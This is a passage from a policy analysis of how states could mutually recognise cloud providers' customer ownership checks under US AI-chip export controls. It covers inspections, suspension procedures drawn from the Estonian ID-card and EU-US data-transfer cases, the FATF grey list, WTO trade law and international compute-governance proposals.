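A Japanese authority or certifier could run these tests with American advice. As a condition of certification, providers could agree that they may be sent test customers at any time during the next year. American officials should not run the tests secretly in Japan, because doing so might break Japanese law and, if discovered, would damage the trust that recognition depends on. Japan could reasonably ask that American providers be tested the same way, given how American company-formation agents performed.

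### Why governments and companies keep inspectors out

Providers' first objection is to showing anyone their customer list, because it reveals who is building what. They especially don't want it seen by an inspector from the country where their main competitors are based. Random sampling can reduce this problem if the provider numbers its customers, lets the inspector choose numbers, and reveals only the names of the customers chosen. A Japanese official, who is bound by Japanese confidentiality rules, could check the full list against the chips in use.

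Data-protection law is a separate obstacle, because customer files contain passports, home addresses and birth dates. Japanese law generally requires people's consent before a company can send their personal data to a third party abroad. In the EU, a demand from a foreign authority does not by itself justify a transfer, and regulators also count letting someone outside the EU view a file on a screen as a transfer. A provider could ask a customer's directors for consent when the customer opens an account. It could also black out most of the personal details, since the American test is mainly about companies, but an auditor would still need those details to check whether an individual shareholder is real or a stand-in.

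The hardest objection is that an official who inspects a company abroad is exercising one state's authority inside another. For many years, China refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, inspect the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law that threatened to ban those companies from American exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn American inspectors reviewed audit papers in Hong Kong. They had insisted on choosing the firms and audits themselves and on seeing the papers unredacted.

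The Bureau of Industry and Security has a similar power. Its officers visit foreign companies to confirm that exported goods are where they should be, and they usually need the host government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if the host government prevents a visit for 60 days, the bureau can put the company on a list that restricts its access to American goods. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. This gives governments a strong reason to cooperate, but it punishes companies for decisions they may have had no part in, so a partner in a recognition agreement would want to settle the rules for visits in advance.

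### Observers and yes-or-no answers

An inspection by the home authority with a foreign observer present is probably the most acceptable compromise. It leaves legal power with Japan and lets the files stay in Osaka, where the American official can read them without taking copies. The risk is that the provider and its government will choose what the observer sees, so the agreement should let the observer pick files by number on the day and ask follow-up questions about any of them. Japan's trade ministry, which administers the country's export controls, could lead the visit if it had the legal power. Until then, an American official could accompany a private certifier with the provider's consent.

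Between visits, officials could ask questions that need only a short answer. European police forces do this with DNA. Police in one country can search another country's database and learn whether there is a match, but they must make a further request to find out whose profile it is. For the Singapore-registered company, officials would ask whether its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Japanese provider would answer from its file and send nothing else.

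The provider must also be able to answer "unable to determine", since it may have failed to trace some of the shares. The states would have to limit the number of questions, because an official who asked about one possible shareholder after another could reconstruct most of the file. If American intelligence suspects the Singapore company, a query about that company alone might alert the provider, and through it the customer. To avoid this, officials could hide the real question among queries about ordinary customers or send it through the Japanese authorities.

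A short answer is reliable only if the check behind it was sound, and the person who asked can't see the evidence. The observer could make up for this at the next visit by comparing a random sample of 59 of the past year's answers with the provider's files.

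## How would recognition be suspended or withdrawn?

If an inspection showed that the Osaka provider's files were unreliable, the United States could reject one customer's file, every file from that provider, or all checks made under Japanese supervision. Each step would affect many more customers than the one before, so it should require stronger evidence and longer notice. The table sets out one workable division with suggested time limits, assuming that Japan has a verification law and that the United States has recognized it.

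| | One customer's verification | One provider's standing | Recognition of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The relying provider, or an authority in either state | The home supervisor, though the accepting state can suspend reliance first | The accepting state's government |
| **Evidence** | A specific error or doubt, such as a missing parent company | A failed sample, failed test customers or hidden customers | Faults that the supervisor left uncorrected, or a weaker law |
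| **Notice** | None | None for dishonesty, otherwise ten working days to respond | Six months, after consultation |
| **Appeal** | New evidence to the relying provider, then to the accepting state's authority | Officials who did not make the decision, then a court | A joint committee, then arbitration |
| **Who must be told** | The customer, both authorities and every provider using the finding | Relying providers, affected customers and other recognizing states | The public |

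The authorities may need to delay telling a customer about an investigation. Otherwise, customers should hear about it quickly, because some can correct an error with a single document.

The United States should not withdraw recognition from Japan just because it has found faulty customer verification files there. Even a good supervisor will oversee some careless providers. If the Japanese supervisor discovers a fault and suspends the provider, that is a reason to trust Japanese supervision. If a state lost recognition every time it reported a fault, it would soon stop looking for faults.

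### How Estonia suspended 760,000 certificates

Under eIDAS, the EU law on digital identity, a state that runs an identity scheme must immediately suspend or revoke cross-border logins, or the compromised part, if a breach makes them unreliable. It must also inform the other member states and the Commission. It restores the service once it has fixed the problem, but must withdraw the scheme if it can't do so within three months. The EU rules for identity wallets, published on EUR-Lex, have a similar three-month limit, and states must also tell affected users and the businesses that accept the wallets when service resumes.

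Estonia's handling of a flaw in its identity cards shows what suspension involves. On August 30, 2017, researchers warned the country's information system authority (RIA) about the chips in cards issued since October 2014. With enough computing power, an attacker could calculate a card's secret key from its public key and impersonate the owner. On September 5, RIA told the public in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) that the risk was theoretical and that all card operations were still valid. In its *Estonian eID article* (2017), the digital-rights group EDRi quotes RIA's view at the time that the risk was "not enough to cancel the cards".

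CERT-EU (2017), the computer emergency team for EU institutions, soon reported a new method that could make the attack more than ten times as efficient in some cases. The original researchers were also about to publish their method. The government suspended the affected cards' certificates, the credentials that make them work online, from midnight on November 3, according to LHV bank's notice *Important information for ID-card users* (2017). The prime minister, quoted in ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*, said he knew of no identity theft but the threat had become real.

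RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports 760,000 suspended certificates in a country of 1.3 million people. Owners could renew them from a home computer or at a police service point, using software released on October 25. About 327,000 people, or 43 percent, had done so by December 8. The rest had until March 31, 2018, to renew their certificates before the authorities permanently revoked them.

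Estonia had waited 65 days after the first warning and used the time to develop a repair. If it had suspended the certificates in early September, their owners would have lost access to online services with no way to renew. By waiting, Estonia risked someone exploiting the flaw first. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports that other countries revoked affected certificates, whereas Estonia's suspension let people repair theirs without much trouble.

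Suspension did not invalidate everything people had done with their ID cards. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, Estonian digital signatures carry a time stamp, so people could prove they had signed a document before the flaw became known. Dated customer files would similarly help a cloud provider tell checks made before a fault began from those made afterward.

A second fault led to a much shorter deadline. The secret keys of more than 70,000 cards had been generated outside the chip, which was less secure. Owners of the about 12,500 cards still in use had two weeks to replace them, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*.

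The Official Journal of the European Union's *Electronic identification schemes notified pursuant to Article 9(1)* (2024) records that Estonia's identity scheme joined the EU's list on November 7, 2018, so the 2017 suspension did not test the eIDAS duty to inform other states. The suspension still exposed a problem with relying on disclosure. The flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide, including some in other countries' identity documents, and Estonia's former president complained that other governments were staying silent. The official warning channels also failed, and Estonia learned of the flaw from the researchers. A recognition agreement should therefore treat a provider that reports its own fault more leniently than one that waits for an inspector to find it.

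### How a court can end recognition in a day

The EU's highest court annulled both decisions that had accepted American data protection as adequate, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, without allowing time to fix the problems. The decisions had let companies send personal data to the United States without extra safeguards. Both times the court objected to American surveillance and to the lack of redress for Europeans, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

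In *Case C-311/18* (2020), the CJEU reasoned that American protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but that US national security requirements overrode the privacy principles participating companies had accepted. A special American court approved surveillance programs each year without reviewing whether the agencies had properly targeted each person. The law set no clear limits on surveillance of foreigners, who could not enforce the relevant presidential orders in court.

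The United States had appointed an ombudsperson to handle complaints, but the judges found this inadequate because the ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The companies that lost recognition were not responsible for any of these faults.

About 4,500 companies were using the first arrangement when it ended (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The second had 5,380 participants, and more than three-quarters of the firms relying on it were small or medium-sized, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Privacy Shield and Transatlantic Data Flows*. In 2020 the court declined to keep the decision in force temporarily, because EU law already allowed some transfers without such a decision. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2020) argues that the exceptions allowing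 those transfers are too narrow to fill the gap.

A week after the 2020 judgment, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the judgment of the Court of Justice* (2020) that there was no grace period and that transfers relying on the annulled decision were now illegal. Companies that had relied on that official finding could use standard contracts instead, but even small ones now had to assess for themselves whether American law, including surveillance law, undermined the contracts. They also had to add safeguards where necessary and stop the transfers if the safeguards were not enough.

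The EU adopted a third decision in 2023, which is still in force. In September 2025, a lower EU court dismissed a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He had to show both that the decision was wrong and that it directly affected him (EU Law Analysis, 2025). His appeal is pending (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025).

A newer threat is the US Supreme Court's June 29, 2026 judgment in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which held that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the data arrangement, and the EU's 2023 decision refers to its independence. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026) asked the European Commission on the board's behalf to assess the effect. The privacy group noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision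 and wants an orderly withdrawal (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). Propp and Swire (2026) argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* that the judgment does not destroy the separate system for surveillance complaints.

The Commission can suspend, amend or repeal its decision, but Skadden considers repeal unlikely in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). On November 19, Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides expected the arrangement to survive. It then had more than 3,700 participants. Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chair, was preparing another case after his earlier ones brought down the first two decisions.

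A court could also end recognition of cloud customer checks, even if both governments wanted to keep it. The accepting state should therefore put a transition period in its legislation, because a period set only in the recognition decision would end when the court struck that decision down.

### How FATF uses a public warning

As a measure short of exclusion, FATF places countries "under increased monitoring", a status usually called the grey list. A country with poor evaluation results normally gets about a year to improve. If serious weaknesses remain, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and announces the listing at one of its three meetings a year. The country then reports regularly on its progress. When it appears to have completed the plan, assessors visit to confirm that the reforms are working, and FATF members decide whether to remove the country from the list. The UAE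 was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024.

FATF tells banks to consider a country's grey-listing when they assess risk, but not to stop dealing with the country. It calls for stronger measures against countries on its separate black list. But banks and investors may still react to a grey-listing. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. In a 2016 study of payment messages between banks, Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad. Other research has found little effect on bank lending, and the estimates are uncertain because countries with weak controls often have other problems that deter investors.

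There is better evidence that listing changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF's standards. This does not show that their banks checked customers more carefully. A similar list for cloud customer checks could prompt Japan to pass a law, though not necessarily to enforce it.

Lists can also be political. In 2021 India's foreign minister credited his government with keeping Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan did have weaknesses to correct, but such remarks make it easier for a listed government to dismiss the findings as hostile.

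### Why the largest penalty may deter least

To deter careless checks, a penalty must be usable as well as large. Suppose, using invented figures, that Japan has 20 recognized providers and one can save $500,000 a year by skimping on ownership checks. Losing recognition would cost each provider $2.5 million. If the United States could only withdraw recognition from the whole country, it might do so in one case out of 100, because this would also hurt 19 careful providers and relations with Japan. The careless provider's expected cost would then be $25,000 (0.01 × $2.5 million), less than it saves by skimping. If the United States could suspend that provider alone, and did so in half of such cases, the expected cost would be $1.25 million, which exceeds the savings.

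The opposite danger is that withdrawal becomes too easy, and the accepting state uses it to seek concessions on other issues, as the EU did with Swiss stock exchanges and medical devices. Providers that expected this would keep repeating checks in case recognition ended.

Smaller measures avoid much of this dilemma, though each has its own weakness:

- **Extra checks.** The United States could require its providers to retrace the parent companies of large customers verified in Japan. This is quick to impose and leaves small customers alone. It could also become permanent, because the officials who imposed it would gain little by lifting it. The requirement should therefore end after six months unless they publish new evidence.
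- **Limits by size.** A temporary limit on the orders for which providers can rely on Japanese checks would reduce the damage from a bad file. It would do less against customers who split their orders.
- **Expiry dates.** These force a review, as the April 2027 date for two Emirati companies on the UAE list should do. But they also let the accepting state end recognition by doing nothing. Recognition should renew automatically unless that state publishes a finding about the checks or their supervision at least 90 days beforehand.

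Extra checks should usually come first, because the accepting state can direct them at the fault it has found. Requiring a published finding would make a pretext easier to expose, though it would not stop a government determined to use recognition as leverage.

### A fault discovered during a three-week job

Suppose a US provider with a data center in Malaysia has accepted the Osaka provider's findings on 400 customers. An inspection of the Osaka provider then finds that 6 of 59 sampled files contain ownership charts that the provider copied from customers without checking. One of the 400 customers is the Singapore-registered company, which has 21 days left in a training job on 1,000 H200s (125 servers).

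Stopping every job at once would punish many honest customers, but letting them all continue unchanged could give a Chinese-owned company three more weeks of computing power and a finished model. The November 2026 rule allows up to 757 H200s without a license even if the parent company is Chinese, so the US provider could compromise by reducing the job to 94 full servers, or 752 chips, while it investigates.

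If the job's speed is proportional to the number of chips, a week on 752 chips completes about 5.3 days of the original work. If the company is cleared after that week and gets its other chips back, the job finishes less than two days late, whereas a complete stop would have delayed it by seven days. Even if the job stayed at 752 chips, it would take about 28 days instead of 21. On the stricter reading of the rule, the limit would apply to all the unresolved customers at the site combined.

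| Time after the finding | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Within 24 hours** | The Osaka provider warns every provider that relies on its checks. They stop accepting its files for new customers and larger orders. |
| **By day 2** | The US provider stops customers with forged papers or a match on a list of prohibited users. It reduces unresolved large jobs to the permitted size and lets small jobs continue. |
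| **By day 7** | It re-verifies every customer renting more than about 63 H200s. Cleared customers get their full capacity back. |
| **By day 30** | It re-verifies the remaining customers and ends service to any it still cannot identify. |
| **By day 90** | The Japanese supervisor restores the Osaka provider's standing if a new sample is satisfactory, and otherwise withdraws it. |

A customer whose training job is stopped need not lose all its work, because training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, from which the job can resume. The US provider should keep the latest checkpoint but block its removal until the authorities decide what to do with it.

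The provider should also prevent large customers whose verification is unresolved from downloading models, since it can't recall a copy. A training job can continue under this restriction. But a company that uses the chips to answer its own users' requests needs outgoing traffic, so the provider would have to rely on the size limit instead.

The Singapore company's job could therefore finish at the reduced size, but the company could not collect the model until it had proved who its owners were. If the ultimate parent turned out to be in Shanghai, the job would stay at or below 757 chips unless the provider obtained a license. The provider would also report the earlier use of more than 757 chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security and hold the model until the bureau replied.

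These deadlines look achievable for one faulty provider. If 20 of the 400 customers are large and each takes an investigator two working days, eight investigators can check them in a working week. The other 380, at two hours each, would take the same team about 12 more working days. If the United States withdrew recognition from all 20 Japanese providers, and each had 400 such customers, the same team would need well over a year. Withdrawing recognition from a whole state therefore needs a longer transition, with the largest customers checked first.

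The agreement should make the Osaka provider pay for the new checks. If the US provider had to pay whenever it questioned a file, it would have a reason not to raise its doubts.

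## What legal form could recognition take, and who could join?

The legal form of recognition determines much of what happens in a dispute and affects which other states can ask to join. The United States is bound by notice periods, arbitration and a duty to pay for new checks only if it has promised them to Japan. If it just puts Japan on a list of accepted states, it can remove Japan whenever it likes.

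### Four legal forms

A **one-sided list of accepted states** needs the least paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security could add one to its export regulations, much as it raised the UAE's status in July 2026, and a listed country such as Japan wouldn't have to sign anything. But someone has to examine the foreign system first, which can be slow. The EU's decisions on foreign data protection are one-sided in form, but they follow years of talks, according to *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII* (Saluste, 2025), a study of how the decisions fit world trade law. The foreign country sometimes changes its own laws during the process. A state can avoid this work by copying another's list. Colombia, which has no EU decision itself, accepts the EU and every country that the EU has found adequate, so it also adopts any mistakes in the EU's assessments.

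A **bilateral agreement** lets two governments promise each other notice, consultation and arbitration. Negotiating one can take years, as it did for the Berne agreement. American presidents conclude many such agreements without a Senate vote, which would save some time, but the bureau would still have to amend its regulations.

An **arrangement among several states** requires fewer assessments than having each state examine every other. If eight states each examine the other seven, they carry out 56 assessments. If a joint team examines each state once and all the members accept its report, eight are enough. The difficulty is deciding whom to admit. A consensus rule lets one member keep out a country for reasons unrelated to its customer checks, while majority voting may require a member to accept checks from a country it distrusts. A workable compromise would be to admit newcomers by majority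 vote but let any member decline a newcomer's checks if it publishes its reasons.

The most ambitious form is an **international body that certifies states**. Aviation has something close to this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines, and other governments decide how to respond to the results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. The US aviation regulator assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines if it does not. Chinese law actually recognizes foreign crew licenses and airworthiness certificates, and can do so safely because the requirements behind them must be at least as strict as ICAO's common minimum.

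The table compares the four forms. The speeds are rough estimates.

| | One-sided list | Bilateral agreement | Arrangement among several states | Certifying body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal act** | A regulation or official decision in the accepting state | A treaty or executive agreement, then changes to each state's rules | Often a non-binding text between agencies, then changes to each state's rules | A founding treaty or charter, then a law in each state |
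| **Speed** | Months, once the assessment is complete | One to five years | One to three years for the founders, then about a year for each newcomer | Several years |
| **Control kept** | The accepting state keeps almost all of it | Each state can withdraw after notice | Each state can leave, but shares decisions on admission | Each state supervises its own companies, but the body decides which states qualify |
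| **End of a dispute** | The accepting state decides, subject to its courts | A joint committee, then arbitration or withdrawal | A members' committee, then suspension or departure | The body withdraws its certificate, and states choose how to respond |

Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about how quickly an international body could be founded. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in late 1944. But the convention came into force only in 1947, and those governments shared an interest in safe flights, while governments today may not share one in cloud computing. Trager and colleagues also wanted states to agree on the structure of an AI body within six months of a global summit, but more than three years later, no such body appears to exist.

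### What trade law permits

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are not entirely free to choose whose checks they accept. Article II of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) requires each member to treat services and suppliers from any other member, "immediately and unconditionally", at least as well as like ones from any other country.

Article VII loosens this duty. When a member authorizes, licenses or certifies service suppliers, it may take account of requirements they have met in a particular country. It can do this by agreement or on its own, even if the two countries' rules differ.

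Other members get a chance to qualify in return. If the United States and Japan made an agreement, they would have to give any interested member an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join it or to negotiate a comparable one. If the United States listed Japan unilaterally, South Korea would have a right to make the case that its requirements deserved the same treatment, but no right to a favorable answer. The United States could refuse if Korean providers did not trace their customers' ultimate parents, though it could not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised trade restriction.

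Article VII also requires a member to tell the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, as far in advance as possible, that it is opening negotiations, so that other members can express interest in taking part before substantive talks begin. The member must notify the Council again when it adopts recognition or significantly changes it. If the United States and Japan negotiated in secret and announced only the finished agreement, they would have broken the requirement to give advance notice.

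Governments have largely ignored GATS Article VII when it comes to data protection. Saluste argues that all 15 of the EU's data protection decisions in force in early 2025 counted as recognition under the article, but neither the EU nor any other member had notified the WTO of such a decision. No WTO ruling has interpreted the article, and scholars disagree about how far it applies to one-sided recognition.

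India has complained in the Council that the European Commission can't explain exactly what standard a country must meet. An opportunity to qualify doesn't help a country much if the test is unclear. The Commission also considers the volume of trade and the overall political relationship when choosing which countries to assess. Saluste finds the review timetable discriminatory as well, because EU law requires a review of newer decisions at least every four years but sets no such interval for 11 older ones. A list for cloud checks could avoid both complaints if the accepting state published its test and reviewed every listed state on the same schedule.

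Article VII may not cover cloud checks. It would fit well if the United States approved Japanese providers because they had met certain requirements in Japan. It would fit less well if an American provider merely reused a customer file from Japan, since nobody would be licensing a supplier. But the United States could be worse off outside Article VII, because Article II might then apply in full and Korea could demand equal treatment without first showing that its checks were adequate. States therefore have a reason to base recognition on the approval of providers.

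### Could a group admit only allies?

If the United States, Japan, Britain and Australia accepted one another's checks and refused to consider anyone else's, they would probably defend this under the GATS security exception, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues cite this exception, which also appears in the WTO agreement on goods, to argue that restrictions on AI trade can be lawful.

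The WTO's security exception is narrow. It covers supplies for armed forces, nuclear materials, action in time of war or "other emergency in international relations", and, under a separate provision, duties under the UN Charter. A group of allies would mostly have to rely on the emergency clause. The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have rejected that view. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, a panel ruled that it could examine whether an emergency existed and whether the measure had a plausible connection to it. Russia won on that test. In 2022, another panel rejected the American defense of a rule on labeling goods from Hong Kong because it found that the situation was not grave enough to count as an emergency. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had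 too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

An allies-only group could therefore defend excluding China more easily than excluding India or Switzerland, with which its members have no comparable conflict. Even then, GATS requires members to inform the Council as fully as possible about most measures they take under the exception.

The group may not need the exception if it admits any state that meets published standards for tracing owners, supervising providers and allowing inspections. China would fail at present because its real-name rules contain no general duty to look for a customer's parent company. If China changed its law, the members could still insist on seeing how its supervisors worked and on reading files there. Even if China met the standards, the United States could accept a Chinese provider's finding about who a customer was and still refuse to serve that customer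 under its export controls, for which it already claims a security justification.

An excluded country could do little to enforce a ruling against the United States while appeals go unheard. The legal argument matters more to partners such as Japan and the EU, which rely on WTO rules in their own disputes. Trager and colleagues also give a practical reason for openness. States outside a club of like-minded countries have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate or to follow them, although such a club can start sooner and share sensitive information more easily. They suggest that a global minimum could coexist with stricter rules among allies.

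### What proposals for AI governance specify

Trager and colleagues propose common rules, with an international body to certify that each state enforces them. Each state would license developers of the most advanced models, as well as data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. A data center would have to account for its chips, refuse to serve unlicensed AI companies or projects, and report customers who trained frontier models. National regulators would supervise the licensees, partly to keep trade secrets away from international inspectors. A small country could ask the international body to monitor its companies.

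Certified states would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that states would impose them automatically instead of having to muster the political will each time. They concede that if a large market left, others might follow.

Certifying a state's supervision comes close to recognition, but the proposal does not provide for a data center in one certified state to reuse a customer check from another. Even if Japan and the United States both had certificates, the US provider would still have to determine for itself who the Singapore-registered company was and whether it had a license.

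Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also want **common rules**, with central oversight as an option. They aim for a system that could halt the training of very large models anywhere in the world. Governments or an international regulator would order providers to verify customers above a threshold of computing power, record the purpose of their projects and confirm compliance with safety rules. Regulators would inspect the records.

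The paper suggests aligning these checks with global sanctions lists, such as the US Treasury's and the UN Security Council's. UN members already have to apply the Security Council's sanctions, but a Japanese provider that had to follow the Treasury's list would let the US government decide which customers it could serve. Recognition of identity findings avoids this because each state does its own screening.

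*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that relies on **central control** and would be governed by a council led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 253,000, which is about 2% of the threshold in the American rule of November 2026.

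Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. If they can see what a chip is doing, they depend much less on knowing who rented it, so customer checks would matter less than they do now. The draft also assumes that the parties do not trust each other, and it supports separate verification by the United States and China. Under recognition, each would rely on the other's work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

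None of these three proposals appears to include an arrangement for states to accept one another's cloud customer checks. The closest idea is still Heim and colleagues' suggestion that providers could report to an allied government. The omission is understandable because they are all mainly about preventing dangerous AI development, and sparing honest customers a second check does little to prevent it.

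### Does the American rule leave partners a reason to negotiate?

Under the November rule, Japanese providers must already look for Chinese ownership, whatever Japan's government does, so the United States gets these checks without conceding anything. Japan can't exempt its providers by passing its own law, and the United States doesn't seem to offer a procedure for accepting such a law.

The rule also makes it risky for other governments to bargain hard. It singles out five countries, including Singapore, for chip licenses, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. American officials may have little room to compromise anyway. Morrison Foerster says the rule arrived amid predictions that Congress would intensely scrutinize how the administration handles chip diversion,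 and an agreement to trust foreign checks could look like a retreat.

The United States can write a rule for a data center in Osaka, but it needs Japan's cooperation to inspect the site. It also has a commercial interest in making compliance easier, because slow or uncertain ownership checks give honest customers a reason to look at other suppliers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it repeated that it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes.

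Among partner countries, Singapore probably has the most to gain, because the licensing rules favor American companies there over Singaporean ones. It could offer to supervise its data centers' customer checks and let American officials observe, in exchange for easier licensing. Japan's government has less at stake at home, but Japanese companies that want to build in Singapore have the same complaint about the licensing rules.

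The November rule also doesn't address hackers who rent a few ordinary servers. Both governments would benefit if providers in the other country knew who these hackers were. On this issue the United States would have to offer something too, because it never completed its own identification rule for foreign customers.

On balance, the rule removes most of the American incentive to negotiate about who must check large customers, since US law already settles that. It leaves more room to trade better supervision for easier licenses. The bureau could do this without a treaty by drawing up its own list and publishing the conditions for joining. Partner governments can ask for those conditions now, while the bureau is still accepting comments on the rule.
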